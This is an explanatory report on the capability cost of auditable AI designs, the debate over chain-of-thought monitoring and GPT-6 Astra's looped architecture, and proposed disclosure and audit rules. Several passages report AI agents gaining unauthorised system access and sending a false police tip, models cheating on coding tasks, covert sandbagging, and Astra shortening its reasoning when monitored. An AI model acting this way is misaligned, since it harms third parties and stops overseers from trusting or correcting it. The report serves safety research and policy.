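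There is no 8-billion-parameter version of Steerling without the concept module, so Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Two older models scored 48.2% and 49.3%, and four others scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. All six used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B. They also had different training data, and most don't generate text by diffusion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module. The compute figures leave out the work of labelling more than a trillion training tokens with concepts.

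### The cost depends on the task

A developer can also add concepts to a finished model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attached small modules to several layers of existing models. The modules turn internal vectors into a limited number of concept values, and the model makes its final prediction from those values alone.

The concept-based model detected toxic comments about as well as an unrestricted model. It was less accurate at classifying emotions, especially rare ones, though a version that started from an already trained classifier lost much less accuracy. When a Qwen model had to pick a missing verb from its whole vocabulary, the version without concepts ranked the candidates better. This may be because a few concept values can hold enough information to choose between two labels, but not among tens of thousands of words.

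To test whether the predictions depended on the concepts, the researchers removed the concept values that most supported each prediction and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. In the Qwen test, the targeted removals had a much stronger effect. This shows that the model relies on those values, but it doesn't show that their names are correct. A language model assigned the names after training, and the researchers say that some values may not have a clear meaning.

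### How much of a model should be readable?

Yang argues that making every part of a language model readable would reduce its capacity too much. A vector of 8,192 numbers has room for only 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for hundreds of millions if any two may have a cosine similarity of up to 0.1. Models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Requiring the concepts' directions to be exactly perpendicular would remove most of that capacity.

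Yang therefore proposes several readable checkpoints inside the model, with ordinary neural computation between them. In a system that processes refunds, one checkpoint could be the refund amount. An auditor could change that amount, and all later computation would have to use the new value. Yang thinks a single checkpoint near the output, as in Steerling-8B, is insufficient because it shows only one stage of a longer computation.

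This argument includes no measurements. It gives a reason why complete readability would greatly reduce the capability of a model of fixed width, but not how much capability would be lost by adding a few checkpoints. Existing models of this kind mostly handle one narrow task, and Yang acknowledges that nobody has built a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose model.

### Smaller models that reason for longer

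Developers can also make a system easier to monitor without changing its architecture. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger model that reasons only briefly, and that the smaller model's chain of thought is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more compute for each answer, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

The compute needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For example, a model with 20 billion active parameters that writes 5,000 tokens uses twice as much compute as one with 100 billion that writes 500. Choosing the smaller model for its auditability would then double the compute per answer, although the smaller model also takes less compute to train.

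A developer who wants the highest possible capability still needs the larger model, because it can reason for longer too. OpenAI measured how well an observer could detect properties of the model's behaviour from its reasoning, but didn't test what happens when someone edits that reasoning. Longer reasoning gives an auditor more sentences to change, but probably also more repetition.

### When the developer pays

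Sparsity, byte-level input, concept modules and longer reasoning all increase the compute needed for every answer. A provider needs a deterministic mode only during an audit, unless it wants to guarantee exact replays of later incidents. Logging has to run all the time so that those incidents can be replayed, but recording the random numbers adds almost no overhead.

A developer who avoids looping and latent reasoning doesn't pay more for its current model, but its models may become less capable than those of competitors who use these techniques.

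Gao and colleagues also tested a method that could limit a sparse model's extra computation to audits, instead of requiring it for every answer. They trained a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task. Customers could use the more efficient dense model while auditors worked with the sparse one, but the results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

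The table gathers the main figures. A dash means that there is no measured figure to report.

| Design choice | Largest scale tested | Performance at equal compute | Extra resources for equal capability | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | — | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Every use |
| Few active neurons | Five layers | — | 8 times as many neurons | Every use |
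| Separate expert outputs | 274 million parameters | Loss 0.197 nats higher, with fewer parameters | — | Every use |
| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | Small offset in small models; no matched 8-billion model | — | Every use, plus data labelling |
| Concept adapters | Existing classifiers and a Qwen model | Little loss on toxicity, more on emotions | — | Every use |
| Readable checkpoints throughout | Narrow tasks only | — | — | Every use |
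| Plain byte-level input | 3 billion parameters | Worse than subwords | — | Every use |
| Facts in a removable database | 360 million parameters | No loss of quality found | Fact labelling and a large index | Every use |
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | OpenAI's reasoning models | — | More compute per answer | Every use |
| Deterministic mode | Small test model | No loss expected | About 60% more time | Audits |
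| No looping | 2.6 billion parameters | Little difference expected | Up to about 4 times the memory for weights | Gain forgone |
| No latent reasoning | — | — | — | Gain forgone |

### Why the figures may not hold at the frontier

The designs with the strongest evidence of more precise interventions are also the smallest. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that weight-sparse models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Gao and colleagues found that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, so larger models might do better. They suggest building sparse research models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. This would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model if the current ratio held at that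 scale.

Forecasts from small experiments can be wrong, as they were for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' curve predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, but the finished model's loss was 2.72. By the formula at the beginning of this section, closing that gap would take about twice the compute. A forecast with this error could easily miss a substantial loss of capability from an auditable design. One measure of the overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) was 1.55 in the finished model. A forecast from compute alone had predicted 2.16, and one that used model size and data separately had predicted 0.62. The overlap also rose sharply late in the main training run, which hadn't happened in the small experiments.

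Many comparisons also lack the right baseline. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe an ordinary language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Auditors may therefore be able to do more with ordinary models than is assumed in the case for special designs. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in the auditable design, plant the same hidden bias in both, and give auditors equal time and compute to find it. None of these studies included such a test, so they measure how much a design reduces capability more directly than how much it improves an audit.

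Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Guide Labs develops the design it evaluates, but it also reported the failed interventions and the late rise in overlap. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI compares its models with competitors' and reports that its own tend to be more monitorable at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from that work, so other developers can run the tests. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for weight sparsity is more credible in this respect, because it comes from the method's inventors and is unfavorable to it.

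## Should developers accept that cost?

Ways to make a model easier to audit range from recording random numbers, which takes almost no extra resources, to weight sparsity, which takes a hundred or more times the compute. Most of the public debate about whether developers should accept such trade-offs is about whether a model must do its long reasoning in words. That debate mostly concerns monitoring, where a person or another model reads the reasoning without editing it. Counterfactual audits of reasoning also depend on whether the model reasons in words, because an auditor can edit the text of a step only if the model writes it down.

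### The case for paying

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning can expose misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a transformer needs to write out its reasoning, because a long chain of steps has to pass through its text. On easier tasks, it may still tend to do so, but the paper describes this tendency as less reliable because a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning could suppress it. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) attributed the existence of readable reasoning to luck.

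The paper, written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends that developers weigh monitorability alongside capability and other safety results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer might reconsider a new architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, or return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. The paper would also allow a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment (how well a model's goals match what people want).

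The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers prefer, all else equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Taken literally, "all else equal" limits this recommendation to cases where choosing such an architecture has no disadvantages. But the brief also suggests that a developer might turn down a slight gain in capability if it made the reasoning much less legible. It adds that other considerations may override these recommendations.

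In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more firmly that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability must not advance at the expense of "scrutability". They point to a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Accountability is a reason to accept this trade-off even when an audit comes too late to prevent harm. A bank that wrongly rejected Aisha still owes her an explanation, and a court may need to know whether her name affected the decision.

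The report that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer drew the strongest objections. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects Greenblatt's reasons and many other reactions. Greenblatt thought Astra's hidden reasoning was probably limited, and worried mainly that developers would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Alex Mallen added that once groups of agents communicate in vectors, a company would find it very expensive to return to words.

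In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) found that several experts were more afraid of the precedent than of Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) called chain-of-thought monitoring a "slender thread" but thought that sacrificing it for what might be a small gain in performance was dangerous.

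Some critics softened their criticism after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this great news but urged companies to go no further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't very worried about twice as many effective layers, but he feared a gradual slide towards many loops.

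### The case for doubt

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doubts that the industry should organise itself around readable reasoning. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Achiam calls it "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thinks protecting it is worthwhile, but expects any strategy that depends on it to fail eventually, and warns against taking lasting reassurance from it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon agrees, calling the chain of thought "at best an epiphenomenon [by-product] of current training methods". Roon thinks developers should preserve the ability to monitor models by whatever means work, and expects the lasting solution to come from reading the models' internals.

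Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers should not break a tool early just because it will eventually fail, while it is useful and has no replacement. Achiam answered that the tool's unsound basis was also a problem. Shavit disagreed, because researchers have developed ways to measure how far they can rely on the technique.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, defends monitoring and also gives the doubters their best evidence. He calls it OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment training works. OpenAI rewards the results of the reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But he also writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

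- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the unsupervised reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything.

None of these is a change of architecture. If Pachocki is right, a developer could give up looping to preserve monitorability and still lose much of it.

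Falling behind can also reduce safety. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them for defence, for example to secure critical computer systems before hostile AI attacks them. He also writes that OpenAI pursued scale because it believed that only a developer at the frontier could influence the effects of advanced AI. He doesn't apply this argument to auditable designs, but it is relevant to them, because a developer that falls behind by adopting one alone may lose influence to its rivals. Pachocki still rejects racing regardless of the consequences, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

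### How much harm do audits avert?

Reading a model's reasoning helps detect misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3-mini in coding tasks. A monitor that read the chain of thought could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model than o3-mini. *Monitoring Monitorability* found the same advantage across a wider set of tests.

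There is less evidence about harm prevented in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This supports oversight in general, but not readable reasoning specifically. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct the attack, but that reasoning hadn't prevented it. Hashim notes that many people think better monitoring of the reasoning could have stopped the attack much sooner.

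For some harms, watching a model's actions may be enough. Astra's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Monitors that saw only the actions worked better on Astra than on its predecessor, and Mowshowitz expects them to catch most of the very destructive actions. These monitors are much less useful against sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

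The value of written reasoning also depends on how much thinking the misbehaviour requires. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* cites its author's earlier tests of eleven models, which readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out their working when using a hint required real computation. OpenAI's tests of Astra had a similar result. When Astra had to solve a hidden maths problem alongside its main task, a monitor that saw everything and knew what kind of problem to look for always detected it.

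A model can treat a loan applicant named Aisha differently from one named Anna without writing out any steps, because a name is a simple cue. In the loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, the reasoning usually left out religion when religion had changed the decision. An auditor can find this bias in any architecture by editing the application. Choosing an architecture that needs written reasoning therefore does more to expose long plans, such as an attack on another company's servers, than to expose simple prejudice.

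Mowshowitz argues by analogy that even that advantage is limited. A revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read their notebook can still use it for train timetables. A model could likewise write down the harmless parts of a plan and leave out the incriminating part. Counterfactual edits could help here, because changing the timetable would change the plot even if nothing in the notebook looked suspicious.

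These studies measure detection, mostly by reading a model's reasoning or internals. They don't show how much harm developers have prevented by editing either, so anyone weighing that benefit against a loss of capability has to estimate it.

### Is architecture or general capability to blame?

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater general capability. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is responsible. Better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer reasoning tokens. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than its stronger sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. But while greater capability could account for a shorter chain of thought, it doesn't explain a pattern reported by Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI: Astra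 shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it knew about a monitor and was doing something it shouldn't.

Astra also has more control over its reasoning. The system card reports tests of whether models could follow instructions about what their chain of thought should look like. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring. Korbak found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

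Mowshowitz argues that general capability can't explain all of this. He would have expected Astra, given its other abilities, to solve maths problems that take 5 to 9 minutes without writing, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured about 30 minutes. AISI warns that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. Mowshowitz also suspects looping, changes in the training data and accidental training pressure on the reasoning, among other causes. He hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a developer can reverse a design decision but can't avoid the effects of capability while making models more capable.

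Training may be able to restore some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

Suppose a bank's model approves half of all applications, so each decision carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If a reader of the reasoning can predict each decision with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. The researchers tested the training method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance through compression or training against a monitor, and it made all three easier to monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which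 would make edits to it more informative. It is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra, whose reasoning became less monitorable for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

If capability is the main cause, a developer gains less from avoiding looping but might still avoid the worst outcome. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view in the summary of *Loss of Oversight*, considers growing capability the dominant problem but describes other risks as more acute and potentially more preventable. A model that takes a thousand steps of continuous thought would be such a risk, since a developer can choose not to build it.

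### How soon could other tools take over?

*Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May 2026 study based on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. It rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitoring at present, and among the most persuasive kinds of evidence for decision-makers. It judges that methods of reading a model's internals can't yet make up for losses elsewhere.

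The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that such a change would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. One reason to doubt that it will happen soon is that such models may be hard to train. For that reason, a researcher who posts as xuan thought it unlikely that Astra ran anything like 100 passes per token. The experts also disagreed about whether developers could prevent enough harm by monitoring actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. If they could, losing the written reasoning would matter less.

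Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest about their own behaviour could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight. Here too they disagreed about whether this honesty would carry over from training to real use.

Roon predicted that within a year some method of examining a model's internals would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitoring in every respect. Greenblatt didn't expect strong, working methods that soon. He noted that such methods could also surpass chain-of-thought monitoring because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value, which would not be reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum's norm could lapse for the same reason if developers compare interpretability with whatever the chain of thought still reveals. Using what the chain of thought revealed in 2025 as the baseline would avoid this.

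Current results support Greenblatt's view. Several methods of reading internal vectors, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the plain transcript for predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Nanda, who works on interpretability, calls the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability". Developers may still need a replacement for it soon. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring by December 2026.

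### Would rivals follow?

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance per year of a serious incident, independently of one another, and an auditable design would halve it:

| Who adopts the auditable design | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5% |
| One developer | 16.4% |
| All four | 9.6% |
| One developer, whose customers move to riskier rivals (6% each) | 19.0% |

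If one of the four developers adopts the design alone, total risk still falls by about a quarter as much as if all four did. The gain disappears only if customers or influence shift to rivals and make them more dangerous. So whether acting alone is pointless depends on the size of that shift, which depends on how much less capable the design makes the model.

Mowshowitz expects developers to preserve too little monitorability if left to themselves, because they bear the whole burden while the public shares the benefit. He also doubts that they will keep their models at a low depth if a high depth works better. Micah Carroll of OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful. As models become more capable, any remaining misalignment does more damage, so Carroll expects responsible developers to find that a lack of monitoring holds them back. Mowshowitz thinks this will soon apply to irresponsible developers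 too, since few customers want an unreliable system, and that would give rivals a selfish reason to preserve monitorability.

Researchers had known about looped transformers for several years without seeing one in a frontier model, as xuan notes. Developers may have held back for the sake of monitoring, or looping may not have worked well enough at that scale. After the news about Astra, Nathan Calvin, one of its early critics, expected other companies to discover the technique soon and perhaps to care less about monitoring.

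Several researchers asked for a common limit. Korbak wants frontier developers to commit to never training an unmonitorable model, and Jasmine Wang called for a standard shared by several companies. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse past a certain point unless it finds other ways to show that its models stay aligned in new situations. OpenAI didn't say what that point was, so rivals don't know what limit they would be matching.

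### The answer depends on the kind of cost

If the auditable option has no downside, a developer should take it, and hardly any of the disagreement matters. Recording noise keys has almost no downside. Even Achiam, who objects to relying on readable reasoning, does not object to having it.

Extra computation is also easy to justify if it is needed only during audits. If deterministic computation takes 60% longer and audits make up 1% of a provider's computation, the provider's total computation rises by 0.6%. That is too little to lose the provider many customers, even if rivals don't do the same. A repeatable test is useful whether architecture or capability caused Astra's decline, and the audits only have to prevent a modest amount of harm to justify such a small increase.

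A permanent loss of capability is harder to justify, and here all four disagreements affect the answer. One way to judge its size is to convert extra training compute into time. If developers' training compute grows fivefold a year, then

delay in years = ln(extra compute) / ln 5

| Compute needed for equal capability | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6 weeks |
| 2.3 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months |
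| 100 times | almost 3 years |
| 1,000 times | over 4 years |

The formula leaves out the extra compute for each answer, which customers would notice as higher prices or slower responses. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor the Frontier Model Forum asks for a delay close to the three or four years that weight sparsity would take. A six-week delay is much closer to the slight loss the Forum has in mind, and a developer could accept it on fairly weak evidence that audits prevent harm.

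It is harder to estimate what developers would give up by avoiding long latent reasoning, because nobody has measured how much capability it would add to a frontier model. The strongest argument for waiting is that a developer who holds back can still adopt the design later, once tools for reading vectors have improved. If Mallen is right, a developer who adopts it now may lose too much by going back. This argument is weaker for a second loop through the same layers, because the loop adds little hidden depth and a developer could drop it from its next model.

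Waiting also does harm if a more capable model would have protected hospitals or power grids from attack. Under a shared limit, a developer would not fall behind rivals who also accepted it, but the limit would delay those defences and give an advantage to anyone who didn't accept it.

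## How could auditability be written into a requirement?

A rule that requires auditable models has to state what a developer must do and how others can check it. A regulator could ban a design, cap a measured property, require models to pass a test, require an interface for interventions, or require developers to disclose and explain their choices. A customer could also write such terms into a contract, as a bank might before using a model to assess loan applications.

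### Five forms of rule

| Rule | What it measures | Who can check it | When it applies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a design | The architecture | Anyone who can see the architecture and training code | Before training | Developers find a design that the ban doesn't name |
| Cap a metric | One number, such as opaque serial depth | An expert who can verify the count | Before training | Developers lower the number without making audits easier |
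| Require a test | What auditors can find out about the model | Independent auditors | After training, before release | Developers train for the test, or the model recognises it |
| Require an interface | Which interventions auditors can run | The auditors who use it | As long as the model is in use | The provider connects it to a different version, or a new component isn't on the list |
| Require disclosure | What the developer chose, and why | Regulators, and the public if the developer publishes it | At release and at regular intervals | Developers give vague reasons or redact the important parts |

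A ban on an architecture takes effect before a developer spends money on training, but it can treat equivalent designs differently. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, so a ban on looping would forbid it and allow a standard 44-layer model of the same depth. A ban makes more sense for a design with no close equivalent among permitted models, such as one that runs a thousand steps of continuous thought.

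A cap on depth would treat the two models alike. But removing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repeated rescaling of small tables would shorten its longest path by 25%, so its developer could meet a stricter cap without changing how much the model can reason. A fixed cap would also go out of date, since ordinary models will reach one and a half times today's depth in about two years if depth keeps growing by 22% a year. Capping no-CoT capability instead would penalise general progress, because models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought.

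A test measures more directly what a regulator wants to know, which is whether auditors can explain a model's behaviour. But by the time a model fails, the developer has already paid to train it and has a strong reason to dispute the result. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan propose a version in which the developer would have to show that moving away from written reasoning doesn't make the model harder to monitor.

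Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue for building interfaces into the model's design. They want "audit hooks" that keep unalterable records of internal states, and architectures that permit precise edits. They expect insurers, certifiers and corporate buyers, as well as regulators, to demand such features. Their position paper doesn't measure what these features would cost. An interface can't guarantee that an edit is meaningful. Even with full access to COCONUT's continuous thoughts, auditors would still have to work out what each vector represents.

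A disclosure requirement restricts developers least. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. But a developer can disclose a problem and still release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra, whose lower monitorability it reported.

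### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after OpenAI published Astra's system card, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) combined disclosure with a metric but set no limit. It has three parts:

- **Verified facts about architecture.** Developers would regularly report how much hidden reasoning or hidden communication between models their architectures allow. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the basic measure, with an outside party verifying it.
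- **Evidence about monitorability.** Developers would publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, for instance every six months.
- **A published policy.** Developers would explain which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they trade performance against monitorability. They would also give a rough idea of how much of their research goes into risky designs, such as the share of computing power and the number of researchers.

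The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood argues that a developer can abandon a design more easily at the prototype stage, and that public research would fall behind if prototypes were exempt.

The verifier might not need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees could be enough if they also had a way to report false statements to the verifier. This would protect trade secrets, but it would rely on an employee noticing an incorrect number and being willing to report it.

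Redwood acknowledges that depth misses some hidden communication. If one agent passes part of its key-value cache to another, depth may rise only slightly even though the agents exchange information that nobody can read. So developers should also state whether their agents share such caches or keep memories as vectors.

As an alternative to depth, Redwood suggests comparing no-CoT capability with overall capability, using ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Suppose earlier models gained one point of no-CoT ECI for every two points of overall ECI. A new method that adds two points overall but four without a chain of thought would have increased hidden reasoning four times as much as the past trend predicts. Unlike a simple cap, this comparison doesn't penalise a model for being better at everything. It requires a serious effort to get the model's best no-CoT performance,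 because a developer who wants a low score could make little effort.

### Disclosing how well monitoring works

A more detailed list of what to report came from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the workshop paper *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest proposed that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought and report four indicators:

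| Indicator | Question | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Can people read the reasoning? | The share of reasoning tokens classified as human language |
| Faithfulness | Does it reflect the model's actual reasoning? | Results from several kinds of test |
| Detection | Does the monitor catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviours it misses |
| Uplift | Does reading the reasoning help? | The monitor's success with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

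If a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions from the actions alone and 85% when it also reads the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the paper under the same title in November. They made access a separate indicator and added details of the model's architecture to it, because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less. For naturalness, they replaced the share of tokens with an average legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They then compared the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, giving all three full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. They conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator, but for four of the five, no developer has done so completely.

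The faithfulness indicator matters most for counterfactual audits because it requires edits to the reasoning. One kind of test changes or removes steps to see whether performance drops as expected. Another rewords the reasoning while keeping its meaning, since a drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information. A third checks whether the reasoning mentions a cue that changed the answer. No leading developer reports all three kinds of test.

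Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can't optimise for them. The drawback is that developers already define legibility and other terms so differently that the scores in Davies and Bearman's comparison can't be compared.

### What the law requires now

The EU has the most detailed provisions. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, describes a way to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

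A provider that signs the Code commits to giving the AI Office a Model Report when it places a model on the market. The report contains a high-level description of the architecture and of how the model differs from the provider's other models. It also covers changes that affect how well safety measures work. The Code's examples include novel architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that has become less legible. As Constantin notes, the Code turns the voluntary reporting that researchers requested in 2025 into a filing with a regulator. The provider also keeps a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years and provides it on request.

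Under the Code, evaluation teams, including independent external ones, should also get access to the model's activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought "as appropriate". The Code gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. A provider does not need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

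The Code still leaves several gaps for a counterfactual audit. It doesn't state whether evaluators may overwrite activations or only read them. It requires reproducible evaluations, but not the ability to replay a particular customer's case. After a serious incident, the provider must analyse the cause and describe the inputs and outputs, but the Code doesn't mention the random numbers or expert assignments that a replay needs. Every provider must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination against Aisha would count only if the provider identified it as a further systemic risk.

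California's law covers internal use more broadly but has less technical detail. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the 2025 law SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The section does not require them to describe a model's architecture, report its monitorability or give auditors access to its internals. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

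New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, so they have the same gaps. The act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority, which might allow the state to add technical items without passing another law.

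### How much an auditor needs to see

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on how much of the evidence comes from the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company. The best current audits reach this level, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
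- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

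Access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team examine sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The assurance an intervention provides can depend on who runs it. If OpenAI ran an activation patch at an auditor's request and reported the effect, the auditor would have to trust that OpenAI had used the deployed model and patched the right layer. An auditor who ran the patch directly would have to take less on trust, but would still need evidence that the interface was connected to the model that customers use.

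Auditors can run their own interventions without a copy of the weights. NNsight is an open-source library that lets a researcher write Python code to read or change values inside a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, hosts large open models and runs such code on its own machines. The researcher sends the code and gets back only the values the code saves. A developer could run a similar service for auditors inside its own data centre.

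Running the code next to the model also avoids moving large amounts of data. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, one vector per layer and token comes to about 260 megabytes for a 200-token loan application, at two bytes per number, while the effect of a patch is a single number. But NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, so it shows that remote interventions work but doesn't show that they keep a closed model's weights secret. A developer would also have to prevent the auditor's code from saving the weights.

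### A sample requirement

The following draft combines an interface, a test and disclosure. It would apply to the models in Redwood's proposal, including internal prototypes. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. **Replay.** The provider keeps the records needed to replay a case for 90 days. When an auditor reruns 200 logged cases without edits, at least 198 must give the recorded decision.
2. **Freeze or rerun.** After an edit, the auditor can keep the original run's experts, routing weights, retained tokens, retrieved documents and number of loops, or let the system choose them again. The auditor can set each of these separately.
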